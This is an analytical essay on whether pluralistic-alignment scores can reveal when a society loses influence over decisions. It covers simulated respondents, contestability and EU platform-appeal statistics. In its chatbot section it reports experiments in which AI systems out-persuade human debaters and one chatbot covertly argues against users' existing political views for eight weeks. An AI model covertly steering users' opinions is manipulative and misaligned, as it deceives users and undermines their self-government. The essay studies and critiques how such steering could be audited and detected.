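To separate the influence of groups with similar preferences, a study needs cases in which one group's opinion changes and the others' do not. Discarding the proposals on which the groups agree doesn't create such cases, and it leaves less data. A study that finds no significant difference between groups may therefore have too few informative cases, so its result is not evidence that the groups have equal influence.

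Results also depend on who chooses the issues. A proposal enters Gilens's data only if a pollster asked about it, and pollsters tend to ask about ideas that politicians are already discussing. After opinion has reversed, the second town's operator could raise its congruence from 4 out of 10 to a perfect score by surveying residents only about the four issues on which the system still matches their opinions. A reader commenting on Gelman's post conjectured that no policy reaches the agenda without support from some faction of the richest 1 percent. If that were true, ordinary voters could get their way on every issue that reached the agenda and still have little say over which issues reached it.

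Those in power can shape opinion. People in countries with generous welfare states tend to support generous welfare, but that support may have led to the spending or come from decades of living with it. In the second town, the automated system could persuade residents to return to their old views on all four issues. Congruence would then rise back to 8, even though no decision had changed. Timing can help identify the cause, since opinion that shifts only after a decision cannot have caused it, though officials sometimes act on shifts they expect.

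Researchers can measure other possible causes of decisions, such as accident figures, lobbying or officials' own views, and check whether public opinion still predicts decisions after accounting for them. But accounting for officials' views can hide real influence. If residents elect councillors for supporting car-free streets, the councillors' views will explain the decision and residents' opinions will seem to add nothing, even though residents caused the decision by choosing the council. A good analysis has to include this indirect influence.

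Researchers can also examine how opinion is supposed to reach a decision. *In a democracy, the people are supposed to get what they want* (2026) lists several conditions that representatives must meet, including perceiving public preferences correctly, having strong enough incentives to act on them, and being able to do so. Researchers can study each condition separately. In the second town, they could learn from the rules alone that no vote can alter the system.

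The most direct evidence of influence comes from changing what people ask for while keeping everything else the same. Enns recommends field experiments, such as those that vary the requests officials receive from the public, along with case studies and studies of donations. Experiments are easier to run on small decisions than on national policy. For larger decisions, researchers can look for events that change public opinion without giving officials a new reason of their own to act, and check whether decisions change too.

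## Whether a pluralism score could reveal lost influence

Unlike a field experiment, a pluralism benchmark does not change what people ask for or record what officials do next. This difference alone does not settle whether such a score could reveal lost influence, because the reasoning has several steps, some of which face serious objections.

### The argument in four steps

1. Researchers calculate a pluralism score from a model's outputs and a record of human views.
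2. Steering capacity depends on how outcomes would change if people wanted something else.
3. Two societies can have identical model outputs and identical recorded views, yet differ in how their outcomes would change.
4. Their scores would then be equal. So a high score doesn't show that influence is intact, and a score need not fall when a society loses influence.

The pluralism score is S = f(M, H), where M is the model's outputs and H is the human reference. Let D be the society's decision rule, which turns people's preferences p into an outcome D(p). People have influence if different preferences would lead to different outcomes, and none if D is constant, giving the same outcome for every p. Because f doesn't depend on D directly, replacing a responsive rule with a constant one changes S only if it also changes M or H.

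Suppose the residents of the two hypothetical towns use the same chatbot and give the same survey answers. The chatbot would then get the same scores in both towns for the share of residents' views it covers, how closely it matches their opinions, and how faithfully it adopts their perspectives. A researcher couldn't use these scores to determine which town has an elected council and which has a system that no vote can alter. A new survey wouldn't help, because if opinion reversed in both towns, each score would change by the same amount in both.

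*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) makes a parallel argument about AI alignment in general. It draws on the economics of delegation and traces misalignment to three sources: badly specified objectives, missing information about what a system does, and conflict among the people the system is supposed to serve. Progress on one doesn't guarantee progress on the others, so a system can perform almost perfectly, and transparently, while serving one group at the expense of the rest. But LaCroix adds that the three sources can be separated only in analysis, and that they affect one another in real deployments.

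The four steps prove that a pluralism score can fail to track a society's capacity to steer, but not that the two are unrelated in practice. A score could still fall when a society loses influence, even though it does not measure influence directly, just as an indoor thermometer's reading usually falls when someone opens a window in winter.

How much this matters depends on what someone claims the score shows. A high score isn't sufficient for influence, because the town with the automated system has the score without the influence. Nor is it necessary, since a city could hold a binding vote on every street while its chatbot recommended broad expansion to everybody. Thought experiments can't rule out the much weaker claim that a score is somewhat more likely to fall when people lose influence than when they keep it, because that depends on how often scores and influence fall together. The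 objections below matter mainly as reasons to think the score is at least weak evidence.

### What 70 works measure

The claim that researchers calculate these scores from outputs and human views depends on what the literature contains, so it could be wrong. Wu and Bodhwani mapped 70 works on pluralistic alignment and related topics that were public by 14 October 2026. Their main table sorts 29 of them by type of pluralism and by human reference. Some works evaluate more than one combination, so the table has 38 entries: 18 for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable pluralism and 4 for Overton pluralism.

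The claim holds for all 29 works, but the way they were selected makes this weaker evidence than it seems. A work qualifies for the table only if it has an explicit human reference and addresses one of the three types of pluralism, all of which concern what a model outputs. The table would therefore have excluded a study of whether decisions follow opinion. Any exceptions are more likely to be among the other 41 works, which Wu and Bodhwani list with their reasons for excluding each.

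| Reason for leaving the work out of the main table | Works |
|---|---|
| No specified human reference | 16 |
| Concerns individual users | 6 |
| Concerns communities, roles or personas | 5 |
| Infers preference groups from data | 5 |
| Has human data but no specified type of pluralism | 4 |
| Has another aim, such as fairness or social choice | 5 |

Most of these reasons concern whose views a work uses and how it represents them, which doesn't affect the argument. The five works with another aim are the most likely exceptions. One is Vishwarupe and colleagues' paper on how models respond to pressure, whose score comes entirely from the models' replies. The other four are about combining preferences fairly or reaching consensus. One of these is Rachel Freedman's *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment: A Pipeline for Dynamic Artificial Democracy*, which Wu and Bodhwani cite as a first step towards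 handling preferences that change over time.

A method that updates a model when people change their minds is closer to responsiveness than any of the standard scores. The classification alone can't show whether Freedman or the others measure responsiveness, and one person did all the coding. But even if a model were perfectly responsive, people's influence over it would matter for a society's decisions only as far as the model makes or shapes them.

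Wu and Bodhwani want the field to look beyond benchmarks. They note that there is still little evidence that pluralistic training improves real-world outcomes, and suggest studying whether users can find minority views, predict how a model will respond to steering, trust it and make better decisions with it. These are worth knowing, but a resident of the town with the automated system could report excellent results on all these measures.

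### When the model makes the decision

The argument assumes that the model's outputs are separate from the society's decision rule. That is true of a chatbot that discusses car-free streets. But if a city lets a model decide which streets to close, the model's outputs are the city's decisions, so a score based on those outputs is also based on decisions.

Suppose the city has a model decide access on 100 streets, each by a random draw weighted by public opinion. If opinion is again split 50–30–20, about 50 streets get broad expansion, 30 get exemptions and 20 keep current access, so the total variation distance is about 0. Voting theorists call this rule a random dictatorship, because picking one resident at random for each street and following that person's preference would give the same odds.

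If the city surveys everyone and keeps the data current, residents have real influence. In a city of 10,000, each person who switches from broad expansion to current access changes the probabilities for every street by 0.01 percentage points. Everyone's opinion counts equally, which most political systems can't guarantee. In this case, the rule that makes outputs accurately match current opinion also gives people influence.

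Suppose the model keeps using the original survey while opinion shifts to 30, 30 and 40 percent. It still divides the streets 50–30–20, so its distance from the old survey is 0, but its distance from current opinion is 0.2. A model with renewed data would divide the streets 30–30–40, keeping its distance from current opinion at 0. Repeated scoring against fresh, independent surveys would therefore reveal that decisions had stopped following opinion, if opinion had moved. Otherwise, the two models would be indistinguishable, as the two towns were before opinion reversed.

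Even in this best case, a pluralism score's ability to detect lost influence depends on who controls the renewal of the survey data. Somebody decides when to run the survey, whom to ask, which options to offer and whether to load the results. Suppose support for broad expansion swings between 40 and 60 percent, and an operator who favors it renews the data only when support reaches 60. The score would be perfect on every renewal date, but when residents turned against the plan, their change of mind would never affect a decision.

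A fixed timetable wouldn't remove the problem entirely. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a system becomes stale if it updates too slowly, but may overreact to passing moods or manipulation if it updates too quickly. A developer who wanted a road kept open could advertise heavily in the week of the survey. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that dominant actors already have disproportionate influence over the preference data used in alignment, because large-scale training requires concentrated computing power, data and institutional authority. The paper doesn't measure the size of that influence, but the incentive it describes would be much stronger if the data determined binding decisions.

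A low score would also be hard to interpret, because a responsible decision-maker often should not sample from opinion. If 5 percent of residents wanted to abolish pedestrian crossings, a lottery would abolish them at about one junction in twenty. Even in the car-free streets example, the lottery gives a resident their first choice only 38 percent of the time on average (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), whereas always choosing the most popular plan would give 50 percent of residents their first choice. A model that always chose the most popular plan would switch whenever a different plan took the lead. Yet its total variation distance from opinion would be 0.5, so it would score far worse than a lottery based on a slightly outdated survey. Wu and Bodhwani make the general point that learning what people believe is different from deciding how to act on it.

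Real decision-making models also seldom follow a rule that anyone can state, and models with similar scores can follow different rules. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) asked whether models decide cases the way an organisation does. They fitted a regression to each model's decisions to estimate how much weight the model gives to each fact about a case, then compared these weights with the organisation's.

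One of their datasets consists of historical German consumer-credit decisions. On a set of 600 applicants, half of whom were originally rated good risks, five models agreed with the original ratings in 44 to 54 percent of cases. Rejecting everyone or approving everyone would have matched the original ratings half the time. But DeepSeek-v3.2 rated 5.5 percent of applicants as good risks, while GPT-5.4-mini rated 68 percent as good risks. Someone who compared only accuracy would think the choice of model hardly mattered, but an applicant's chance of approval could differ by a factor of twelve.

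The study supports the argument only partly. On the credit cases, all five models did about as well as a coin toss, whereas a simple regression reached 71.5 percent, so the models' similar scores reflect a shared failure at the task. The other dataset contained 1,000 European Court of Human Rights cases about the right to a fair trial. There, models that weighed the facts more like the court also predicted its rulings more accurately, with a correlation of 0.85. Output scores can therefore provide information about a decision rule, and the credit cases show only that we can't assume they do.

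Weller and Barkett also worked only from outputs. They could estimate the weights because each fact was present for some applicants and absent for others. An auditor could test the influence of public opinion in the same way, by giving a decision-making model many different survey results for otherwise identical streets and recording whether its decisions change. This would be a much better test of influence than comparing the model's decisions with one survey. It would not show whether the city gives the model genuine surveys and carries out its decisions.

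Even a model with current data may not respond to it sensibly. When Weller and Barkett told Grok 4.1 Fast how its decisions differed from the lender's, including that it rated too few applicants as good risks, the share it rated as good rose from 37.5 percent to 99.5 percent. When they described the lender's policy to the models, the models gave more weight to loan duration and the state of the applicant's bank account, but not to sex or foreign-worker status. That resistance may be welcome, since the lender's old policy was probably discriminatory. It may also mean that models can't adopt an arbitrary policy, and Weller and Barkett couldn't tell which. The difference matters to a city that expects its instructions to determine the outcome.

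### Chatbots and the opinions that steering starts from

Most models advise people rather than make decisions, but their outputs may still affect a society's capacity to steer, because residents can't campaign for a plan they have never heard of. If people increasingly learn about public questions from chatbots, a company could narrow debate by narrowing what its chatbot says. The chatbot's coverage of different views would fall as soon as the company made the change, perhaps months before anyone voted differently. Researchers could detect the drop from outside by asking the chatbot the same questions every week, so a falling score could serve as an early warning.

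There is strong evidence that talking with a chatbot can change people's opinions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters, a group that included four world champions who had researched the topics in advance. The advantage seems to come from the volume of text, since an AI system limited to messages of human length, sent at human speed, did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

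When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. But companies can repeat conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that suppliers of persuasive models could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone had equal access to the models.

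These participants had agreed to discuss a policy for a median of 14 minutes, which people rarely do with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions. For eight weeks, one version covertly argued against each user's existing view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used a normal version and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

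The covert version moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36, equivalent to changes of about 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a monthly payment of $1,500. The covert effect was too small to distinguish from zero. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had come across the subject, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics, but 40 percent still never encountered it. Those who did encounter the arguments moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations.

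The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade more openly to achieve much, which would be easier to detect. They argue that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot says, so independent auditors could catch it by watching for more politicised answers to the same prompts. This is the best support for treating changes in outputs as an early warning.

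The experiment also shows why a standard pluralism score might miss the change. The chatbot argued for basic income with people who opposed it and against it with people who supported it. As with sycophancy, questions that leave out the user's opinion might not reveal this behavior, and the conversations could look balanced when pooled. An audit would have to simulate users with known opinions and include ordinary conversations about jobs and money as well as direct questions about policy.

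An answer can also mention every view and still persuade people towards one of them. Across 13 conditions in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation explained 89 percent of the variation in how far opinion moved, and participants were poor at telling which claims were false. An answer about car-free streets could give ten facts in favour of one plan and one for each of the other two, and still achieve full coverage on a test that looks for mentions. OvertonBench's human ratings would be more likely to reveal this imbalance.

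False alarms would be common too. A score can fall because a new release writes shorter answers or because the benchmark's judge has changed. Suppose covert steering lowers a score 60 percent of the time, and the score falls 20 percent of the time without it. A fall should raise the estimated probability of covert steering from 10 percent to 25 percent. But people can also lose influence in ways that don't change the chatbot's answers, such as through a law that stops the council from changing the traffic system. If only a third of losses involved covert steering, the same fall would raise the estimated probability of lost influence from 10 percent to only about 16 percent. These rates are invented, and anyone who proposes the score as a warning needs real ones.

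A chatbot can change people's minds without reducing their influence. Suppose it persuades most residents to oppose a closure, and the council then cancels the closure. The decision followed opinion, so residents still have their influence over the council. But if the company behind the chatbot chose the arguments to suit itself, residents' capacity to set their own direction has suffered. That capacity may have improved if the chatbot told them something true and important. A coverage score alone can't distinguish these cases.

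The evidence so far suggests that covert chatbot persuasion on a single issue is a modest threat. Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which they expected opinion to be easy to move, and they expect smaller effects on more polarised ones. But they deliberately gave the model a restrained instruction, they didn't train it to be more persuasive, and participants knew they were in a study. Neither experiment tested omission, the danger that coverage scores are best suited to detect. Peter and colleagues found that post-training makes models much less likely to name some responses to climate change. Nobody has yet measured whether people then stop asking for those responses, so the early-warning argument has the least support on omission, even though the scores are most relevant there.

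### Representation and joint decisions

Supporters of pluralism metrics may reply that this criticism misses the metrics' purpose. Researchers built them to check whether models represent people's views, and other fields study how groups make decisions. Sorensen and colleagues never claimed that a distributionally pluralistic chatbot would keep a council accountable. A city needs both good representation and good voting rules, and it would be odd to dismiss a measure of one because it doesn't measure the other.

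As a defence of the metrics, this is right. It also concedes that a high score is not evidence of collective control unless something connects representation to decisions. The closest thing to a connection within the field is Sorensen and colleagues' jury-pluralistic benchmark, in which a welfare function w combines each juror's rating jᵢ of a response y to a query x:

w(x, y) = w(j₁(x, y), …, jₙ(x, y))

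Suppose three jurors rate one plan 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and all three rate another plan 0.6. If w takes the average, the first plan wins by 0.67 to 0.60. If w considers only the least satisfied juror, the second wins by 0.6 to 0.2. The benchmark therefore contains an explicit rule for joint decisions, which the standard scores lack, and anyone can see how that rule affects a minority.

However, the people who build the benchmark choose the jury and the rule. A model scores well when its responses please those jurors under that rule, whether or not the jurors could replace the rule or make anyone adopt the winning plan. Sorensen and colleagues expect that training may require computer models of the jurors, though they would prefer that people check the final evaluation. If nobody did, the benchmark could run for years without consulting the jurors.

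A score could even rise while influence declines, if accurate simulations gave officials a reason to stop asking people. Suppose 60 percent of residents support a street closure and a model predicts exactly that, so the council decides that an annual consultation is no longer worth the cost. Two years later, support has dropped to 45 percent, but the model, which learned mostly from older text, predicts 57. The council keeps the closure because it believes the closure is popular.

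The model is now 12 percentage points away from what residents think, but the latest survey is the old one, and the model is only 3 points away from that. If the developer releases a new version that predicts 60 again, the score will improve even though the prediction has moved further from current opinion. When the council cancelled the consultation, it took away the residents' means of being heard and stopped collecting the data that could have exposed the problem.

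In a consultation, residents can also say that the council asked the wrong question, propose closing the streets only on school mornings, report that ambulances are arriving late, and meet others who share their complaints. A model that predicts answers to a fixed questionnaire might reproduce the percentages perfectly without giving residents any of these opportunities.

Such a substitution seems plausible, since estimating opinion without asking everyone is part of the purpose of distributionally pluralistic models. Sorensen and colleagues list simulating populations and piloting surveys among these models' uses. Chen and colleagues found a close match with overall opinion, which would also reassure a council that checked nothing else.

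There is direct evidence that relying on simulated respondents would sometimes mislead a council. Chen and colleagues' simulated respondents often pointed to the wrong group as holding an attitude most strongly, and the models that Saha and colleagues tested were poor at tracking changes in opinion. These results strongly support the claim that simulated respondents would be a poor replacement for consultation when opinion is changing. But the researchers studied how well models predict answers, not what officials do with the predictions, so their results only indirectly support the claim that public bodies will replace consultation with simulated respondents, and don't support any estimate of how often this will happen.

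The same technology could increase residents' influence if officials used it differently. A council could test a questionnaire on simulated residents, find that one question is confusing, and fix it before asking real people. It could also use a predicted disagreement between neighbourhoods to decide where to hold extra meetings. In both cases the simulation comes before the consultation, and residents can still correct its predictions about what they think.

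Whether a rising score is evidence of more influence or less therefore depends on how officials respond to a good score. A rising score might go along with more influence if they use the model to improve consultations. But if they cancel consultations because of a good score, a rising score would make a loss of influence more likely, and it would be a mistake to find it reassuring.

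## Contestability: challenging and reversing decisions

Contestability is the practical ability of affected people to challenge a decision, or the rules behind it, and get it changed. If a council cancels its consultation because a model predicts residents' answers well, residents may still be able to challenge the council's next decision. Measuring contestability requires finding out what happens after people object.

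The philosopher Philip Pettit made contestation central to his theory of democracy. In his view, people are free when they can effectively challenge any power over them, a condition he calls non-domination. By this standard, residents of the town with the automated system were unfree even while its decisions suited them, because nothing required later decisions to do so.

Pettit (2004), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, argues that democracy needs contestation as well as elections. Pettit points out that few people would call a country democratic if its elections were faultless but its courts were not independent. Pettit (2009) describes citizens who check their government together at elections, and individually or in smaller groups between them. Stuart White, in Democratic Audit's *Taking democracy seriously demands that we identify and address the danger* (2014),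 explains how this departs from Rousseau, who on Pettit's reading expects an outvoted minority to accept the result. Pettit's citizens go on opposing it, which can help a society steer. If a city votes for car-free streets, for example, the people who voted against them may be the first to report that ambulances are arriving late.

Suppose the city closes its streets and an automated system decides which residents may still drive there. It refuses a permit to a woman with limited mobility. To contest the refusal, she needs five things:

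- notice that the system has made a decision about her;
- reasons specific enough to answer;
- standing, meaning a recognised right to bring the challenge;
- a reviewer with the authority to issue the permit, not just to pass on her complaint;
- a remedy in time, since a permit is little use after she has missed six months of hospital appointments.

A challenge can fail if any one element is missing, and small losses at each stage add up. If 80 percent of the wrongly refused residents who reach each of the five stages get past it, about 33 percent (0.8⁵) end up with a usable permit.

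### One refusal or the rule behind it

Suppose the system refused her because it recognises only people on a disability register, which omits her since her condition comes and goes. A conscientious reviewer would find that the system applied its rule correctly and uphold the refusal. She needs a way to contest the category itself. Another resident might need to contest the data, because the register is two years out of date. Changing the rule would also help people who never appealed.

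Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, similarly distinguishes outcome pluralism from procedural pluralism. Outcome pluralism concerns what a system produces and covers all three types that Sorensen and colleagues defined. Procedural pluralism concerns who has authority over the categories, the evidence, how judgments are combined, and later revisions. A model could describe every resident's view of which streets are accessible even if residents had no say over its use of photographs to judge accessibility.

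One of Mushkani's cases is a two-year project with 30 community organisations to train an image generator to depict inclusive public spaces. Participants proposed 634 concepts, and workshops reduced these to six criteria, including accessibility, safety and comfort. The resulting dataset has 37,710 pairwise comparisons drawn from 13,462 images. In held-out tests, people preferred the trained model's images to the original model's more often than the reverse.

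Participants helped write the criteria, which most annotators cannot do. But the training method needed a winner for each pair, so the developers used majority votes to turn judgments on several criteria into one preference. Many comparisons were marked neutral, which might mean that the two designs were equally good, that the pictures showed too little, or that people disagreed in a way no single winner could express. Mushkani also found only partial evidence, or none, that participants kept any authority over how others later revised and used the work. Mushkani co-wrote the original study and offers it as an illustration, not as proof that the method fails.

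Mushkani proposes a five-part audit that covers whether affected people can contest categories, labels and measures (ontological openness); what counts as evidence, including whether lived experience does (epistemic inclusion); whether participants have decision rights or only a chance to speak (procedural authority); whether reports preserve disagreement, neutral answers and abstentions (evaluation pluralism); and who remains responsible after release (lifecycle accountability). For each part, auditors record whether the evidence is documented, partially documented, absent or unknown. They also record their own disagreements instead of averaging them.

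The audit produces no number, and Mushkani does not present it as validated. Nobody has tested whether independent auditors would reach the same findings or whether using it improves anything. It is most useful for distinguishing forms of procedural authority. Consultation lets people speak, a veto lets them stop a release, and a right of appeal requires a named person to respond. A workshop is evidence of authority only if it had binding consequences or somebody was required to respond to it.

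Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles its models should follow. According to *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (Peter and Devlin, 2025), the company adopted only one of the principles the public voted for when it built later models, although it acknowledged that the public's list overlapped little with its own. The exercise would do well on parts of an audit of inclusion, but the participants couldn't require Anthropic to act on the result.

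### From a complaint to a change of course

A challenge can also succeed on paper and change nothing, because the institution can't act on it. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, reviewed 72 references on national control of AI and related subjects, and derived five conditions for a society to learn from its mistakes with a technology. Applied to the city, they would work as follows:

1. Somebody recognises that ambulances are arriving late and keeps a record of it.
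2. The record passes from the ambulance service to the department that runs the traffic system.
3. People who raise the problem have protection, and their challenge has consequences.
4. Some authority can order a correction.
5. A workable alternative still exists, such as another supplier or a return to manual control.

Tran uses two hypothetical hospitals to show that a hospital can meet one of the last two conditions without meeting the other. In the first, an oversight committee can order the hospital to suspend an AI system, but the hospital cannot run the service safely without it. In the second, the hospital could easily switch to a different system, but nobody has a duty to consider a well-founded complaint. The first hospital could truthfully report that it has an oversight arrangement, and the second that it has an alternative, but neither could reliably change course.

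To learn whether an institution responds to challenges, researchers have to trace a particular challenge to the person who decided on it, and then to what the institution did. Counting reversed decisions would not be enough. As Tran notes, a hospital may have a sound process for correcting decisions that no incident has yet required it to use. Another may drop its supplier because of a price rise, without having learned anything from complaints.

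Tran concludes that international indicators leave correction and exit largely unmeasured. The indicators Tran examined, from the OECD, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, cover research spending, broadband, skills, policies and general preparedness for AI. On the OECD's 2024 measure of the policy environment, the United States scored 0.87 and France 0.71, against a median of 0.44 for 38 countries. These scores describe formal conditions and would not show whether a French hospital had ever answered a challenge or tested a way out of a contract. Tran's conclusion covers these three sources of national statistics, and some sectors do publish records of appeals.

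### Four candidate indicators

One possible measure of contestability is how often people override an automated system's decisions. In *The Agentic Economy*, Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) say researchers should measure the capacity for human override, but note that harmonised data on it are not yet available worldwide. Even with the data, the override rate would be hard to interpret. A low rate could mean that the system is accurate or that staff approve whatever it produces. Frequent overrides could also add errors. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 wrong, and a clerk reverses 100 of the 1,000 at random. On average, she corrects 10 errors and introduces 90, raising the total from 100 to 180.

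Appeal availability, the share of decisions that people have a right to appeal, is easier to establish from the rules. But a right can be hard to use. Reporting illegal content on Facebook and Instagram used to take between 11 and 20 clicks, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Their owner, Meta, promised to reduce this to two, and the European Commission made the promise binding on 30 November 2026. A measure of appeal availability would not register this change.

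The reversal rate, the share of appeals that succeed, looks like a better guide because it records results. Take the same 1,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong. People appeal 20 of the wrong ones, and the reviewer reverses 10. The reversal rate is 10/20, or 50 percent, which sounds like vigorous oversight. But only 10 of the 100 errors have been corrected, because

share of errors corrected = share of errors appealed × share of those appeals that succeed = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1

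The table compares this case with two others. All three have 100 errors, and the reviewer upholds every correct decision.

| Case | Wrong decisions appealed | Correct decisions appealed | Reversed | Reversal rate | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20 | 0 | 10 | 50% | 10% |
| More unfounded appeals | 20 | 30 | 10 | 20% | 10% |
| Appeals become easy | 80 | 80 | 40 | 25% | 40% |

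Unfounded appeals lower the reversal rate from 50 to 20 percent without changing the number of errors corrected. Making appeals easy lowers the rate from 50 to 25 percent but corrects four times as many errors. An operator could get a high reversal rate by discouraging everyone except people with overwhelming cases from appealing.

The number of appeals is just as ambiguous, because the 80 people who didn't appeal may not have cared, may not have known they could, or may have thought it was hopeless. Complaints to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, rose by 54 percent in 2025, from 2,264 to 3,490. Agence Europe's *Complaints to European Ombudsman jump by 54% in 2025* (2026) reports that this was partly because AI tools had begun suggesting the Ombudsman to people who asked for help with the EU administration. At least some of the people who didn't complain in earlier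 years were therefore probably unaware that they could, rather than satisfied.

An independent audit can distinguish between these explanations. Suppose an auditor draws 200 of the 1,000 decisions at random, whether or not anyone appealed, and outside experts decide each case afresh. If they find 20 errors, the best estimate for all 1,000 decisions is 100 errors, give or take about 40. Ten reversals would have corrected roughly 7 to 17 percent of them. The auditor could also ask people in the sample why they didn't appeal. But if the experts apply the existing rules, they will conclude that the woman with the intermittent condition was correctly refused, so somebody also has to examine the rules.

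The last candidate is time to remedy, but an average can mislead if it covers only finished cases. If a reviewer settles five appeals in 10 days each and leaves five others open for a year, the average is still 10 days. It would be better to report the share of all appeals that ended in a usable remedy within, say, 30 and 90 days.

### Appeals against online platforms in the EU

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has produced one of the largest records of people challenging automated and human decisions. When a platform removes a post or suspends an account, it must give the user a statement of reasons. The user can complain to the platform, then take the dispute to a certified outside body or to court. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) counted 630 million statements of reasons from eight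 platforms in the second half of 2025.

According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems, and platforms reversed 30 percent of them. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the reports of very large platforms for the second half of 2025. Where platforms disclosed outcomes, they decided 45.3 million complaints and fully or partly reversed the original decision in 39.1 percent of them. The reversal rate was 46.2 percent at TikTok and 9.6 percent at YouTube.

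These reversals corrected many errors, but they don't show what share of all errors the platforms corrected. TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints. Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok's entries in the EU's public database included 169 million actions it had taken on its own initiative under its terms, while its own report listed 259 million. Even if all the reversed decisions were among these actions, they would make up only about 4 percent of the first total or 3 percent of the second. Nobody outside TikTok can tell how many of the unchallenged actions were wrong.

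Platforms publish accuracy figures for their automated moderation, but these are no substitute for an audit. In the reports that Trujillo and colleagues analysed, YouTube gave an accuracy of 98.9 percent for user content and a recall of 0.15 percent, where recall is the share of violations that a system catches. Both figures can be true if nearly all content is harmless, because a system that flags almost nothing is then nearly always right.

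Hardly anyone takes a dispute beyond the platform's internal complaint process. Maynard counted 14,989 disputes submitted to outside bodies in the same six months, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. Of the 7,770 that reached a decision, 85.5 percent went against the platform. A closer look at one body suggests that much of this rate may have a cause other than poor judgment by the platforms.

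Appeals Centre Europe, a certified body based in Ireland, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it made about 10,300 decisions and found for the user in 88 percent of them. In 7,378 cases, however, the user won by default because the platform had not supplied the disputed content. When the Centre could review the content, it overturned the platform's decision 59 percent of the time. It received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about account suspensions but could review the content in fewer than 150.

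Winning also doesn't guarantee a remedy, because the outside bodies' decisions are not binding. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report figures from User Rights, a German dispute body where some of them work. User Rights found the platform's original decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of concluded cases. Yet only 69 percent of complainants at TikTok, and below 7 percent at Meta's platforms, got what they had asked for. A reversal rate based on User Rights' rulings would hide most of this difference between platforms.

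A remedy can also come late. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to decide. A Czech photographer who disputed Facebook's removal of a picture in December 2025 got it back in March 2026. That delay may be tolerable for a photograph, but restoring a post about a January election in March would be useless.

The European Commission's external *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, found that the system works but depends on better cooperation. It identified five problem areas: which decisions qualify, how platforms and dispute bodies exchange information, whether platforms tell users about dispute settlement, fees, and whether platforms carry out the decisions. Apart from fees, these correspond closely to the requirements of standing, reasons, notice and an effective remedy.

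Nearly all of these challenges concern single decisions. In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99 percent of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms, not to remove content reported as illegal. Appeals Centre Europe checks whether a platform followed its own policies, taking account of any human-rights standards built into them. A user can therefore use it to show that Facebook misapplied its nudity rule, but not to change the rule. Regulators can force broader changes, but slowly. The Commission opened its case against Meta in April 2024, and Meta's commitments on reporting and complaints became binding 31 months later. Ströbele Romero (2026) objected in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* that the commitments left problems such as unjustified account suspensions unsolved.

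Language models have no comparable record yet. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, after the period these figures cover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

### Delay, fees and organised challengers

If anyone can challenge any decision, a city may never finish closing a street. Backlogs are a danger too. *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports 860,000 open cases in UK tribunals at the end of March 2026, up 16 percent in a year, because new cases came in faster than the tribunals could settle them. When tribunals are this far behind, making appeals easier to file can slow remedies for everyone.

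But a right to challenge a decision need not suspend it. The city could keep its streets closed while it hears objections, and issue temporary permits to people whom a delay would seriously harm. Mushkani answers the worry about paralysis similarly, with institutions that make provisional decisions, give public reasons, record dissent and specify what would trigger a revision. Tran adds that scrutiny has drawbacks, and that repeated reviews which produce no new evidence or assurance may themselves be a failure. The sensible goal is therefore a limited number of reviews that can lead to changes.

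Fees are a common way to limit weak appeals. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) describes a laboratory game by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec that tested outside dispute resolution for content moderation. In the game, dispute resolution made platforms' decisions more accurate when complainants paid a significant fee, refunded if they won, and the outside body's decision was binding. The EU's final law dropped the binding decisions and made the fee optional and nominal. Because users choose which body hears their case, competition has pushed fees to zero at all eleven.

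Sullivan and colleagues argue that the result rewards quantity over quality. They write from the perspective of an industry partnership whose member platforms pay for these disputes, but they are right that the EU never tested the version it adopted. Their evidence doesn't show that a fee would be the best fix. A refundable €10 fee would deter some people with hopeless cases but also some with strong cases and little money, and even a well-chosen case is pointless if the platform ignores the ruling.

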